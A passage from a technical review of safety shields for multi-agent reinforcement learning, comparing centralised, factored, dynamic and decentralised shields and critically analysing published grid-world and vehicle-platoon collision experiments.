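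The paper's definition of the safety game also has a gap. As printed, it doesn't exclude observations that contradict the abstraction. The environment could therefore pick d = 0 while the robots stand four cells apart, and the system would lose whatever it did. Taken literally, the definition leaves no winning states and hence no shield. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid the problem by counting such contradictions as wins for the system. The experiments did produce working shields, so the error is probably in the write-up, not the software.

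### Driving into the end wall

The corridor also shows how easily an abstraction can leave out a real transition, in this case by recording only the distance and assuming that every move succeeds. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their specification.

Suppose blue is in cell 5, orange is in cell 6, and a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is. Both robots propose "right". The distance is −1, and (right, right) is one of the six joint actions marked safe in the table, so the shield allows it. The wall blocks orange, blue enters cell 6, and the robots collide. In the abstraction the distance stays at −1, but the actual distance is now 0.

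The shield can even cause this collision. If the robots propose (right, left) in the same position, the shield has two corrections that change only one action, and one of them is (right, right). A shield that breaks the tie by choosing (right, right) replaces one unsafe joint action with another and penalises orange for it. The robots could plausibly reach this position, because a robot earns its reward by reaching cell 6.

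The correctness argument is still valid, but its first premise is false here because the abstraction doesn't cover every real transition. One fix is to keep the distance as the only observation and add blocked moves to the abstraction. After (right, right) at d = −1, the new distance could then be −1 or 0, so the shield has to forbid this joint action everywhere in the corridor. Because blue might be in cell 1, the shield also has to forbid (left, left), which leaves four joint actions instead of six.

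This version is safe but slower. If the robots are in cells 3 and 4 and both choose to go right, blue has to wait one step while orange moves ahead. The repair also changes how the shield corrects (right, left). None of the four remaining joint actions contains blue's "right" or orange's "left", so the shield has to change both actions and penalise both robots.

A better repair adds two bits to the observation, one for whether the left-hand robot is in cell 1 and one for whether the right-hand robot is in cell 6. The shield then forbids (left, left) only when the robots are in cells 1 and 2, and (right, right) only when they are in cells 5 and 6. In the three other adjacent positions, all six joint actions remain available. If the starting cells are known and moves never fail, the abstraction could also track the positions by counting moves.

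The designer has to know about the walls in either case. In the 2024 dissertation *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments*, ElSayed-Aly acknowledges that shielding needs general information about the underlying model and that this information is not always available. ElSayed-Aly therefore also develops a method that uses temporal logic to design rewards that encourage some behaviours and discourage others.

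### Raising the penalty for collisions

A simpler alternative to a shield is to increase the penalty for collisions until they become negligibly rare. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this on four grid maps named ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. Each map has two agents, each of which has to get from its start to its own target. In addition to the rewards described earlier, an agent receives a penalty of 10 for driving into a wall. An agent that reaches its target stays there, and the episode ends when both have arrived.

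They used two learning algorithms without a shield. In *independent Q-learning*, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning and treats the other agent as part of the environment. In *CQ-learning*, an agent takes the other agent into account only in states where the two need to coordinate. For each penalty size, they did 10 independent runs, each with 1,000 episodes of training followed by 10 of evaluation.

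With independent Q-learning, raising the penalty never guaranteed an evaluation without collisions, and it made the agents take many more steps. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid the risk of colliding. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly even at fairly low penalties, but it couldn't guarantee zero collisions either.

Agents have good reason to give up when the collision penalty is high. Suppose the only route to a target worth 100 carries a 10% risk of one collision. Ignoring any penalty for steps, the expected reward for the trip is 100 − 0.1C, where C is the collision penalty. Once C exceeds 1,000, the agent does better by staying where it is. A shield avoids this trade-off by preventing the collision without changing the reward for reaching the target.

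Penalties also come too late to protect the agents during training, because an agent has to collide before it can learn that collisions are penalized. And no penalty can prevent a collision caused by a random exploratory move.

The agents kept exploring at a rate of 5% during evaluation. On the MIT map, the shortest solution takes 18 steps. If both agents act for all 18 steps, even a perfectly trained pair would make at least one exploratory choice in about 84% of episodes (1 − 0.95^36). Some of the collisions in evaluation may come from these choices rather than from what the agents had learned, and the results don't separate the two.

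### Results with and without the shield

For the main comparison, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues added the centralised shield to CQ-learning. They kept the collision penalty at 30 and used the same numbers of episodes and runs as before. Each entry below gives the steps, reward and collisions, in that order.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning with shield |
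|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 30.35 / −10.20 / 20.3 | 8.66 / 89.53 / 0.4 | 7.03 / 93.85 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 46.58 / −19.17 / 11.6 | 10.96 / 88.96 / 0.2 | 12.08 / 88.44 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 20.84 / 77.33 / 0 | 42.93 / 30.38 / 0.9 | 28.38 / 73.94 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 34.80 / −160.18 / 72.6 | 13.97 / 84.78 / 0.3 | 11.97 / 88.44 / 0 |

The steps and rewards appear to be averages per episode, but the collisions must be totals over the ten evaluation episodes of a run. On the ISR map, 20.3 collisions per episode would lower each agent's reward by 609 points, which is impossible with an average reward of −10.20. About two collisions per episode would be consistent with that average. CQ-learning without a shield therefore had 4, 2, 9 and 3 collisions on the four maps, in 100 evaluation episodes per map.

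The shielded agents had no collisions in evaluation, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report none during learning either. For some maps, the evaluation figures alone are weak evidence. On Pentagon, if the true risk of a collision was 2% per episode, 100 episodes would still pass without a collision about 13% of the time. The correctness proof is the main reason to expect no collisions, and the experiment shows that the abstractions were good enough for the proof to apply in practice.

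On three of the four maps, the shield also led to higher rewards and fewer steps than CQ-learning alone. The largest gain was on the MIT map, where the reward rose from 30.38 to 73.94. Avoided collisions account for only about 2.7 points of this gain, at 0.09 collisions per episode and 30 points each. The agents also took 14.55 fewer steps, which accounts for about 15 points. The remaining 26 or so probably come from driving into walls less often or reaching the targets more reliably. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable, which would fit this pattern. In the training curves, the shielded agents had the highest accumulated reward most of the time, and the unshielded agents' rewards tended to spread further downwards.

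On Pentagon, the agents needed 12.08 steps with the shield instead of 10.96, and their reward fell from 88.96 to 88.44. These are averages over ten runs with no measure of spread, so it is hard to say whether such a small difference in reward is real.

The result that fits least well is that independent Q-learning, the simplest learner, did best on the MIT map without a shield. It had no collisions in evaluation, took 20.84 steps and earned a reward of 77.33, compared with 28.38 steps and 73.94 for the shielded agents. But the same algorithm had about seven collisions per episode on SUNY, so its success on MIT is no reason to trust it on other maps. Even on MIT, 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence.

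The MIT result also doesn't show that the shield lowers rewards, because the two learners differ in more than the shield. CQ-learning did badly on this map, and adding the shield more than doubled its reward. Comparing independent Q-learning with and without a centralised shield would isolate the shield's effect, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### More than two agents

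All the shields in the experiments took less than two minutes to compute on a machine with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. But ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on these grid maps.

The number of joint positions and joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes a single shield hard to compute for larger teams. On a map with 50 free cells, two agents have 62,500 combinations of joint position and joint action, three have about 15.6 million, and four have about 3.9 billion. If a two-agent shield took two minutes to compute and the time grew in proportion to the combinations, a three-agent shield would take more than eight hours and a four-agent shield almost three months. The solver might run out of memory much sooner.

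A coarser abstraction reduces the number of states, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of robots. In the corridor, the two robots have 36 joint positions but only 11 possible distances between them. Each robot after the second adds another distance, which multiplies the number of combinations again. Each added robot also triples the number of joint actions, regardless of the abstraction.

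The same problem affects other shields that control a whole team from one place. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* discusses one in which only some of the agents switch to a backup policy when there is danger. This resembles the fewest-changes rule and keeps interference small, but the shield still has to consider all agents together, so according to the paper it does not scale.

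## Several shields, each guarding part of the space

Two robots at opposite ends of a warehouse can't collide in the next few steps, so a shield that checks every combination of their moves does a lot of unnecessary work. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' other method, *factored shielding*, avoids much of this work. It divides the map into regions and computes a separate shield for each. Each shield checks only the agents in its region.

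When a shield guards two agents in a block of 3 × 3 cells, each agent is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block. Each has seven possible actions, because the shield needs "join" and "leave" as well as the five moves. That gives (10 × 7)² = 4,900 combinations of joint position and joint action. Six such blocks cover a 54-cell map with 29,400 combinations, and doubling the map doubles that number. By comparison, a centralised shield for two agents on the 54-cell map must handle 72,900 combinations, and doubling the map quadruples that number.

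The same six shields can also serve a team of ten, as long as no shield has to check more than two robots at once. Each additional robot a shield can handle multiplies its combinations by 70, so the designer has to set a maximum, and no more robots can enter a block that has reached it. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the method therefore brings no significant gain unless very few agents ever interact.

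Each shield accounts for any combination of agents, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues can compute all the shields before learning starts. They choose the regions by hand and leave automatic methods to future work.

### Crossing a border

In the six-cell corridor, a left shield guards cells 1 to 3 and a right shield guards cells 4 to 6. The algorithm goes through three phases at every time step.

In the *factorisation* phase, the algorithm uses each agent's location to find the shield responsible for that agent. If an agent's proposed move would cross a border, the algorithm assigns the agent to the shields on both sides and translates the move into "leave" for the old region and "join" for the new one.

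In the *shielding* phase, each shield checks its own agents' actions and replaces unsafe ones with a default action. In the corridor, the default action is "stay".

In the *coordination* phase, the algorithm compares the two results for each agent at a border. The agent crosses only if one shield has approved "leave" and the other has approved "join". Otherwise it carries out the default action. Every agent whose action has changed receives the penalty c.

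Suppose orange is in cell 4 and proposes "left", while blue is in cell 2 and proposes "stay". The right shield checks "leave" and accepts it. The left shield checks the pair (stay, join), which would put blue in cell 2 and orange in cell 3. This is safe, so orange crosses, and from the next step only the left shield checks orange.

Suppose blue is in cell 3 instead. The pair (stay, join) would put both robots in cell 3, so the left shield replaces it with (stay, stay). The right shield has approved "leave", but both shields must approve the move, so orange stays in cell 4 and receives the penalty.

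If a third robot, green, is in cell 5 and proposes "left", its move is safe only if orange leaves cell 4. The right shield cannot yet determine whether the left shield will accept orange, so it has to stop green until orange has gone.

These shields observe which cells their agents are in, so their abstraction can include the end walls. The centralised shield for the corridor observed only the distance between the robots.

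### Why the regions are safe together

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue for safety in three cases. If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps the agents in its own region safe, and the regions together cover every agent. If an agent crosses and both shields allow it, the crossing causes no violation in either region. If the new region's shield rejects the crossing, the agent takes the default action, which is safe for the agents in the old region because that region's shield already accounts for a rejection.

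They do not discuss the reverse case, in which the old region's shield refuses the move and the new region's shield accepts it. For collisions this is harmless, because the robot does not arrive in the new region.

Planning for refusal also prevents robots from driving through each other at a border. Suppose blue is in cell 3 and proposes "right", while orange is in cell 4 and proposes "left". If both moves succeeded, each region would end up with one robot, so neither shield would detect two robots in the same cell. But the left shield has to allow for blue having to stay in cell 3, where orange would hit it. It therefore refuses orange, and the right shield refuses blue for the same reason.

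The argument holds only if each agent has a default action that is always safe. A robot that can stop at once has one, but the cart from the single-agent example does not. Suppose a border runs between positions 3 and 4, and the cart is at position 3 with speed 2. Even braking takes it to position 4, so the neighbouring shield cannot keep it out. The designer would have to make the cart slow down well before the border.

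The shields must also use only the default action when they correct an agent at a border. Suppose blue is in a border cell of a two-dimensional map and proposes to leave, while green proposes to move into blue's cell. A shield that could choose any safe correction might move blue up and let green enter the cell. The coordination phase would then replace "up" with "stay" because "up" is not "leave", and green would drive into blue. If "stay" is the only correction allowed, the shield has to stop green instead.

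Finally, the specification must split into rules for single regions, as "no two robots in the same cell" does. The rule "at most two robots in the whole building may charge at once" doesn't split this way, because no single shield monitors every charging robot.

### The price of the borders

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested factored shields on the same four maps as the centralised shield, again with CQ-learning and two agents. Each factored shield guarded a 3 × 3 block of cells. No collisions occurred with either kind of shield. The entries below give the steps and the reward.

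| Map | One centralised shield | One shield per 3 × 3 block |
|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.03 / 93.85 | 7.31 / 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 12.08 / 88.44 | 13.20 / 84.88 |
| MIT | 28.38 / 73.94 | 29.96 / 37.96 |
| SUNY | 11.97 / 88.44 | 14.02 / 83.77 |

The paper describes the learned policies as similar in quality. That is fair for ISR and roughly fair for Pentagon and SUNY, but on the MIT map the reward fell by almost half. Elsewhere, the paper acknowledges that factored shielding sometimes leads to worse policies, for example because switching shields causes delays.

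Delays explain little of the MIT result, though. The agents took only 1.58 more steps, which accounts for less than 2 of the 36 points they lost. The rest could come from driving into walls, missed targets, or the shields' own penalties if the reported reward includes them. One or two bad runs out of ten could also have lowered the average, but the results include no measure of spread.

For larger teams, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used MADDPG, a CTDE deep learning algorithm in which each agent also learns models of the other agents' policies from their observed actions. Four agents had to reach their targets in an open plane. The researchers divided the plane into steps of 0.1 and assigned one shield to each block of 5 × 5 steps. The agents earned more the closer they were to their targets and lost 1 point for a collision.

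In the "cross" task, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in 20,000 training episodes, or roughly once every 97 episodes. In the "antipodal" task, they collided about 14,419 times, or 0.72 times per episode. With factored shields, the agents never collided in either task. This is the clearest benefit of factoring, because a centralised shield for four agents was not feasible.

The shields did not noticeably affect the reward in the cross task, but in the antipodal task the unshielded agents earned more. The collision penalty was only 1 point, and their collisions reduced each agent's reward by less than a point per episode on average, so the reward hardly reflects the damage. Without a centralised shield for comparison, it is unclear how much of the lost reward is due to the borders and how much to collision avoidance itself.

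### Shields that follow the agents

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) object that factored shields leave agents stuck at borders between regions. In their main example, one agent follows another towards a border. The shield can't verify that the neighbouring region will admit the leader, so it stops the follower, even though both moves would have been safe.

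In the corridor, this happens when orange is in cell 3, blue is in cell 2 and both propose "right". A centralised shield lets both robots move, but the left shield makes blue wait for a step. In a long file of robots, each robot behind the leader has to wait in the same way, because it can enter the border cell only after the robot ahead has left it. One robot therefore crosses the border every two steps instead of every step.

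Xiao and colleagues replace the fixed regions with *dynamic shields*, which follow the agents. At first, each agent has its own shield, which covers every state the agent can reach in the next k steps. At each time step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together. A group gets a new shield when its members change or its old shield expires. Two agents that meet therefore share one shield until they part, and then each gets its own again. The shields replace unsafe actions and apply penalties as before.

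In the corridor, blue and orange would now share a shield that covers both moves, so blue could follow without waiting.

The size of a dynamic shield depends on k and the size of the group, but not on the map. On an open grid, an agent can reach at most 13 cells in two steps, so a group of two agents has at most 169 joint positions and a group of four has at most 28,561. If the whole team gathers, the method becomes centralised shielding, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The short look-ahead is meant to keep even this case manageable.

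The method also needs more communication and computation while the agents are running. The grouping step needs the whole team's positions, and the agents in a group have to share their states. Each new shield has to be ready before the agents act, but Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how the computing time grows. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* says this kind of online communication is often unrealistic, and Adalat and colleagues develop shields that work without it.

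### Looking far enough ahead

As the single-agent cart showed, a shield that looks only k steps ahead can miss an unavoidable crash, and faster agents need a larger k. Suppose the floor is dry and the cart starts at position 0 at its top speed of 3. With k = 2, the shield lets the cart hold its speed, because it can move to position 3 and then brake to position 5 without crashing. But it reaches position 5 with speed 2 and crashes on the next step, whatever it does. With k = 3, the shield detects this crash and makes the cart brake immediately. For this cart, k must be at least the top speed.

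Xiao and colleagues claim to prove that every joint action is safe at every step. Their proof shows that each shield prevents violations while it is in use, but not that the next shield starts from a state in which it can still prevent them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* raises the same objection. The gap matters for agents with momentum, but not in a grid world where every robot can stop immediately, because k = 1 is then enough to prevent collisions.

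The grid experiments used CQ-learning with four agents and five independent runs. Factored and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions. With dynamic shields, the agents earned higher maximum rewards and needed fewer steps in the best case. This supports the objection about borders, but the best episodes are weak evidence of how long agents usually wait.

Xiao and colleagues also tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents with momentum in an unbounded plane, which rules out computing factored shields for the whole space in advance. They gave the agents a braking action and gave the shields the true dynamics. In a task where 12 agents had to spread out over their targets, MADDPG with a collision penalty averaged 38.2 collisions during testing. With dynamic shields it had none, and its reward was −129 instead of −141.

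Control barrier functions, which come from control theory and limit how an agent may approach the edge of a safe set, also prevented every collision. Their reward was −138 with 12 agents, but with four agents they did slightly better than the dynamic shields (−75 against −77). The spread between test runs was larger than the difference between the two methods with four agents and about equal to it with 12, so neither method is clearly ahead.

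In a further experiment with unknown dynamics, Xiao and colleagues removed the braking action and trained a small neural network on 300,000 recorded runs to predict an agent's next position from its position, velocity and action. The agents collected this data by acting at random before any shield existed, so the guarantee can't cover that phase.

With the learned model, the safety rate stayed above 90% and fell by no more than 5% when the team grew from four agents to eight. The printed formula for this rate counts the steps with collisions, but it must be meant to count those without. Even at 95%, an average of five steps in every hundred would involve collisions. This is safer than learning with penalties alone, but falls far short of preventing all collisions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model can build up and undermine the guarantee.

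### Safe but standing still

If the shields refused every move, the robots would never collide, so the specification □¬collision would hold, but they would also never arrive. Arriving is a *liveness* property, meaning that something good eventually happens. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) notes that shields for finished policies have so far focused mainly on safety.

A shield can keep a team safe but leave it stuck. If both robots at the doorway propose to enter and the shield stops both, neither moves. If their policies are fixed and always choose the same action in the same state, they make the same proposals at every later step. During learning, penalties and random exploration can break this *deadlock*. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also kept 5% exploration in their evaluation, which may have freed agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck.

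The best measurements of this problem come from multi-agent path finding, where every agent has to reach its own goal without collisions. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of correcting the same trained neural network. The simpler one makes colliding agents wait. Each wait can block another agent, which must then wait too, so a single conflict can hold up a whole group.

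Their alternative uses an algorithm called *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking* (PIBT), which also considers each agent's second and third choices. The agent with the highest priority reserves its preferred cell. Any agent already in that cell temporarily inherits the higher priority and has to find another cell to move to. If it can't find a free one, the first agent tries its next choice. At the doorway, blue enters first while orange waits. When blue needs orange's cell, orange has to step aside.

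With 100 agents, the simple correction solved 42% of the test problems and PIBT solved 97%. With 200 agents, the figures were 0% and 59%. Neither correction allows collisions, so the whole difference is in how much progress the agents make. Randomly varying the order in which agents tried their actions also helped, because agents that always used the same order often moved back and forth between the same few states.

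PIBT doesn't guarantee that every agent arrives, and with 300 agents this network solved none of the problems. Even so, *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), which mainly uses the same approach, reports that recent studies have found PIBT substantially improves learned policies. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) adds a separate rule for progress. If the corrected moves would return the team to an arrangement it has already visited, the rule temporarily forbids one of the responsible actions and requests a different set of moves.

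Better correction also makes it harder to judge what the agents have learned. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) warns that better correction can change how methods rank. The same caution applies to results on the MIT map, where the reward depended heavily on the kind of shield.

A shield can also protect progress directly. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that blocks actions after which the environment could keep the agent from its goals forever. The agent can then still reach its goals from every state it visits, but the shield doesn't force it to pursue them, so it could still wait forever.

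Anand and colleagues go further and change the probabilities in a finished policy so that the agent makes progress. A user can adjust the strength of this change while the agent is running, for instance to send a robot to its charger when the battery is low. The method needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The experiments used a single robot, so they do not show how well the method would resolve conflicts in a team.

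For a team with factored shields, a simpler option is to add a deadline. This turns "every join request eventually succeeds", a liveness rule that a safety game can't enforce, into "every join request succeeds within five steps". The new rule is a safety rule because a violation can be detected after five steps. The rule automaton then has to count the steps for each waiting agent, which makes the game larger.

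The deadline can also leave the team without a shield. In the grid experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, agents stay at their targets once they arrive. If one agent's target is in the only passage between two regions, no shield can let the others through until that agent moves.

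## Shields for agents that act without communicating

Centralised and factored shields both depend on communication while the robots are moving. If the robots can't communicate, each one needs its own shield, which lists the permitted actions based on what that robot observes.

The agents choose from their lists independently, so every combination of listed actions must be safe. If L_i is agent i's list, the product L_1 × L_2 × … × L_n must contain only safe joint actions. Adalat and colleagues call such a product a *rectangle*.

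### Two agents, two actions

In the paper's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. At the doorway, 0 could mean "wait" and 1 "enter".

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | safe | safe |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | safe | unsafe |

A cautious designer might list an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Action 1 fails this test for both agents, so both lists are {0}. The only joint action left is (0,0), so neither robot ever enters the doorway.

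Two larger choices are also safe. The lists {0,1} and {0} permit (0,0) and (1,0), while the lists {0} and {0,1} permit (0,0) and (0,1). But no pair of independent lists permits all three safe joint actions. Agent 1 needs action 1 on its list for (1,0), and agent 2 needs it for (0,1), but together those lists also permit the unsafe joint action (1,1). A centralised shield can permit all three because it checks the joint action.

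The designer therefore has to decide in advance which robot may enter, and that choice can affect the reward. Suppose the team earns 10 for (1,0), 4 for (0,1) and nothing for (0,0). The lists {0,1} and {0} then allow a reward of at most 10, the lists {0} and {0,1} allow at most 4, and the cautious lists {0} and {0} allow only 0.

The cautious lists have the advantage that a robot that waits is safe even if the other robot's shield fails. Under the larger lists, a robot that enters is safe only if the other robot keeps to its list. The larger lists therefore add a fifth premise to the four of single-agent shielding, which is that every teammate's shield works.

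### Splitting a central shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis compute a centralised shield and split it into one shield per agent. For each state of the shield and each observation, their algorithm picks any joint action that the central shield permits and puts each agent's part of it on that agent's list of allowed actions. It then tries adding the agents' other actions one at a time, and keeps each one only if every new combination is safe.

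In the two-by-two example, the result depends on where the algorithm starts and which agent's list it tries to extend first. If it starts from (0,0) and first tries adding action 1 to agent 1's list, the only new combination is (1,0), which is safe, so the list becomes {0,1}. It then rejects action 1 for agent 2, because that would also allow (1,1), which is unsafe. With these lists, the team can earn 10. If the algorithm tries agent 2 first, it ends with {0} for agent 1 and {0,1} for agent 2, and the team can earn only 4. Starting from (0,1) also leads to 4, in either order. The algorithm doesn't use the reward to make these choices, so whether the team can earn 10 is a matter of luck.

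Melcer, Amato and Tripakis compare the outcome to a right of way. One agent may choose freely as long as it leaves the other a safe action, and the other has to accommodate it. At the doorway, robot 2 has to wait even if robot 1 never tries to go through.

The agents must also be able to identify the shield's next state after an added action. Suppose each agent controls a valve and can see the flow through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. A valve with no flow may be closed, or it may be open and dry by chance. If the shield's next state depends on which is true, the agents can't identify that state and won't know which lists apply. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that could lead to two different shield states with the same observation.

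These two conditions ensure safety because the central shield permits every combination of listed actions and each agent can always determine the shield's state, so the team obeys the central shield without communicating with it. The theorem assumes that all agents can determine the same safety-relevant observation and that every action is always available. If the central shield's safe joint actions in every state are the Cartesian product of one action set per agent, and its states are always identifiable, the individual shields together permit every joint action that the central shield permits.

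The central shield must be computed before it can be split, so splitting does not make larger teams feasible. In the tests, computing the central shield took about five minutes and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

These tests used the same four grid maps as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, with two agents and 25 joint actions. Averaged over the shield's states, the central shield permitted 23.30 joint actions and the split shields permitted 22.07. The split shields therefore blocked 2.93 joint actions per state, about 72% more than the central shield's 1.70. The difference in permitted actions looks small because the average includes states where the agents are too far apart to collide.

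The agents trained with independent Q-learning for 2.5 million steps, with 10 runs per setting. The table below shows returns with their standard errors, and the last column also gives the number of collisions in 100 test episodes. There were no collisions with either kind of shield.

| Start | Map | Central shield | Split shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 (12.3) |
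| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 (0) |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 (4.8) |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 (0) |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 (2.0) |
| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 (0.4) |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 (0.9) |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 (0.4) |

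Splitting a shield probably reduces reward on some maps. The split shields had the lower return in six of the eight settings, and with random starts on Pentagon and SUNY the gap is more than twice its standard error. The paper itself concludes that neither kind of shield consistently performs better.

The table also includes results for independent Q-learning with and without a central shield, a comparison that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did not run. With fixed starts, the two returns differed by less than 1 point on three maps, and on SUNY the unshielded agents did slightly better. The shield removed the collisions but did not raise the reward. The large gain on the MIT map with CQ-learning may therefore have depended on that algorithm or on its much shorter training.

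The shield used only the agents' relative positions, and its abstraction contained no walls. If the abstraction also assumed that every move succeeds, the end-wall collision from the corridor could happen again. However, no shielded agent collided in the tests. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis report that several earlier versions of their abstractions had subtle but serious bugs.

In another task, two agents with momentum had to stay within 10 cells of each other without colliding, and observed only their relative position. With random starts, unshielded agents broke these rules 115.7 times in 100 episodes. Shielded agents never broke them, because the shield computes their relative speed from successive positions.

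The split shields also led to a higher return than the central shield (80.5 against 70.8), even though the central shield permits more. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest this happens because a central shield may permit an action at one moment and forbid it at the next for reasons the agent cannot see, which looks to the agent like non-stationarity. However, when they repeated the task in that paper, the discounted returns were 26.0 with split shields and 29.7 with the central one, each with a standard error above 3, so the split shields may not have a real advantage.

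### Promises in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, replaces the central shield with one for each agent. Each agent observes only some of the variables, and its shield comes from a small model that contains only those variables.

The main example is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front. The front car drives partly at random. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once per second, it brakes, coasts or accelerates. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A crash damages both cars and brings them to a standstill.

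Car 2's local shield can't guarantee a safe gap to car 3 on its own, because car 1 could hit car 2 from behind, and car 2 could then no longer control the gap. Car 1's shield must therefore guarantee that car 1 never hits car 2. The algorithm can then compute car 2's shield assuming that this guarantee holds, car 3's shield assuming that car 2 keeps its distance, and so on up the line. This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Agent i has a local rule φ_i and may rely only on the rules φ_1 to φ_{i−1} of the agents before it.

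Car 1's shield ensures that car 1 meets its guarantee whatever the other cars do. Car 2's shield works whenever car 1 meets its guarantee, so it works for car 1's actual behaviour. The same reasoning applies to each later car in turn. The fixed order rules out a circular argument, in which car 1 is safe because car 2 is, and car 2 is safe because car 1 is. The proof also requires that the local rules together imply the global rule, that a local shield exists for each agent, and that in every state at least one joint action satisfies all the shields.

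A local shield may also count an observation as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe. Brorholt and his co-authors explain this condition with a version of the two-by-two example in which each agent can see only its own choice. A choice of 1 fits both (1,0), which is safe, and (1,1), which is not. If the local shields counted 1 as safe because of (1,0), both would permit it and the agents could end up at (1,1).

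This condition alone leads back to the cautious lists. To recover (1,0), the designer can give agent 2 the local rule "always choose 0". Agent 1 then needs no rule and may choose either action. The designer has to come up with agent 2's rule, however. Brorholt and his co-authors wrote all their local rules by hand and describe finding them as an art.

Local shields take far less time to compute than a central shield. For three cars, the computation of a central shield was stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full rule, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine following cars could use copies of it.

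The promises also make learning easier. Since no car will hit it from behind, a car's observations depend only on the cars ahead. The cars can therefore learn one at a time, starting with car 9, just behind the leader. Once car 9's policy is final, car 8 learns to follow car 9, and so on. The policies of the cars ahead no longer change while a car trains or afterwards, so non-stationarity disappears. This method, called *cascading learning*, works only if the agents' dependencies don't form a loop. Each agent also minimises only its own cost, so car 9 doesn't learn to drive more smoothly to help the cars behind it.

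A run's score was the sum of all nine gaps over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. The best score for cascading learning was 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. Shielded cars that acted at random scored 71,871, or about 80 metres. Brorholt and his co-authors also trained unshielded cars with MAPPO, a widely used CTDE algorithm, and added a penalty of 1,600 for each unsafe step. The best MAPPO policy scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Other MAPPO runs often ended above 100,000, mostly because of penalties.

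In a second test, with a network of ten chemical production units, computing the local shields took less than a second. Cascading learning had the lowest cost, at 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a shielded learner that controlled all units together. So the cautious shields don't always raise the cost.

### Promises certified together

A fixed order fails when two agents need each other's promises. Suppose two robots carry a plank, and if one end falls, so does the other. Robot 1 can promise to keep its end up only if robot 2 does the same, and vice versa. Whichever robot comes first in the order has no earlier promise to rely on, so it can't make its own.

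Adalat and colleagues solve this by checking all the promises at once. A *contract* assigns each agent a promise, written as an LTL safety rule, and each agent may rely on the others' promises. In the two-by-two example, one contract has agent 2 promise □(p_2 = 0), where p_2 is its choice, and agent 1 promise nothing.

The algorithm certifies a contract if it meets two conditions. The promises must together imply the global rule, and the team must be able to keep them from the starting state. To check the latter, the algorithm compiles each promise into an automaton and runs all the automata alongside the environment. It begins with the set W₀ of all combined states in which no promise has been broken, and shrinks it:

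W_{k+1} = { x in W_k : some rectangle of actions has all its possible outcomes in W_k }

This is the computation for a central shield, with a rectangle of actions in place of a single joint action. A single joint action is a rectangle with one action per list, so the final set is as large as a central shield's winning region for the same promises. Within each state, however, the agents get only one rectangle and lose any safe joint actions outside it. By default, the algorithm picks the rectangle whose lists contain the most actions in total. In the two-by-two example, {0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1} tie under the global rule alone. Agent 2's promise to choose 0 breaks the tie in favour of {0,1} × {0}.

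Circular reasoning is sound here because the argument is an induction over time. Both ends of the plank are up at the start, and if both are up at one step, every combination of listed actions keeps them up at the next. So neither promise ever fails, and together they imply the global rule.

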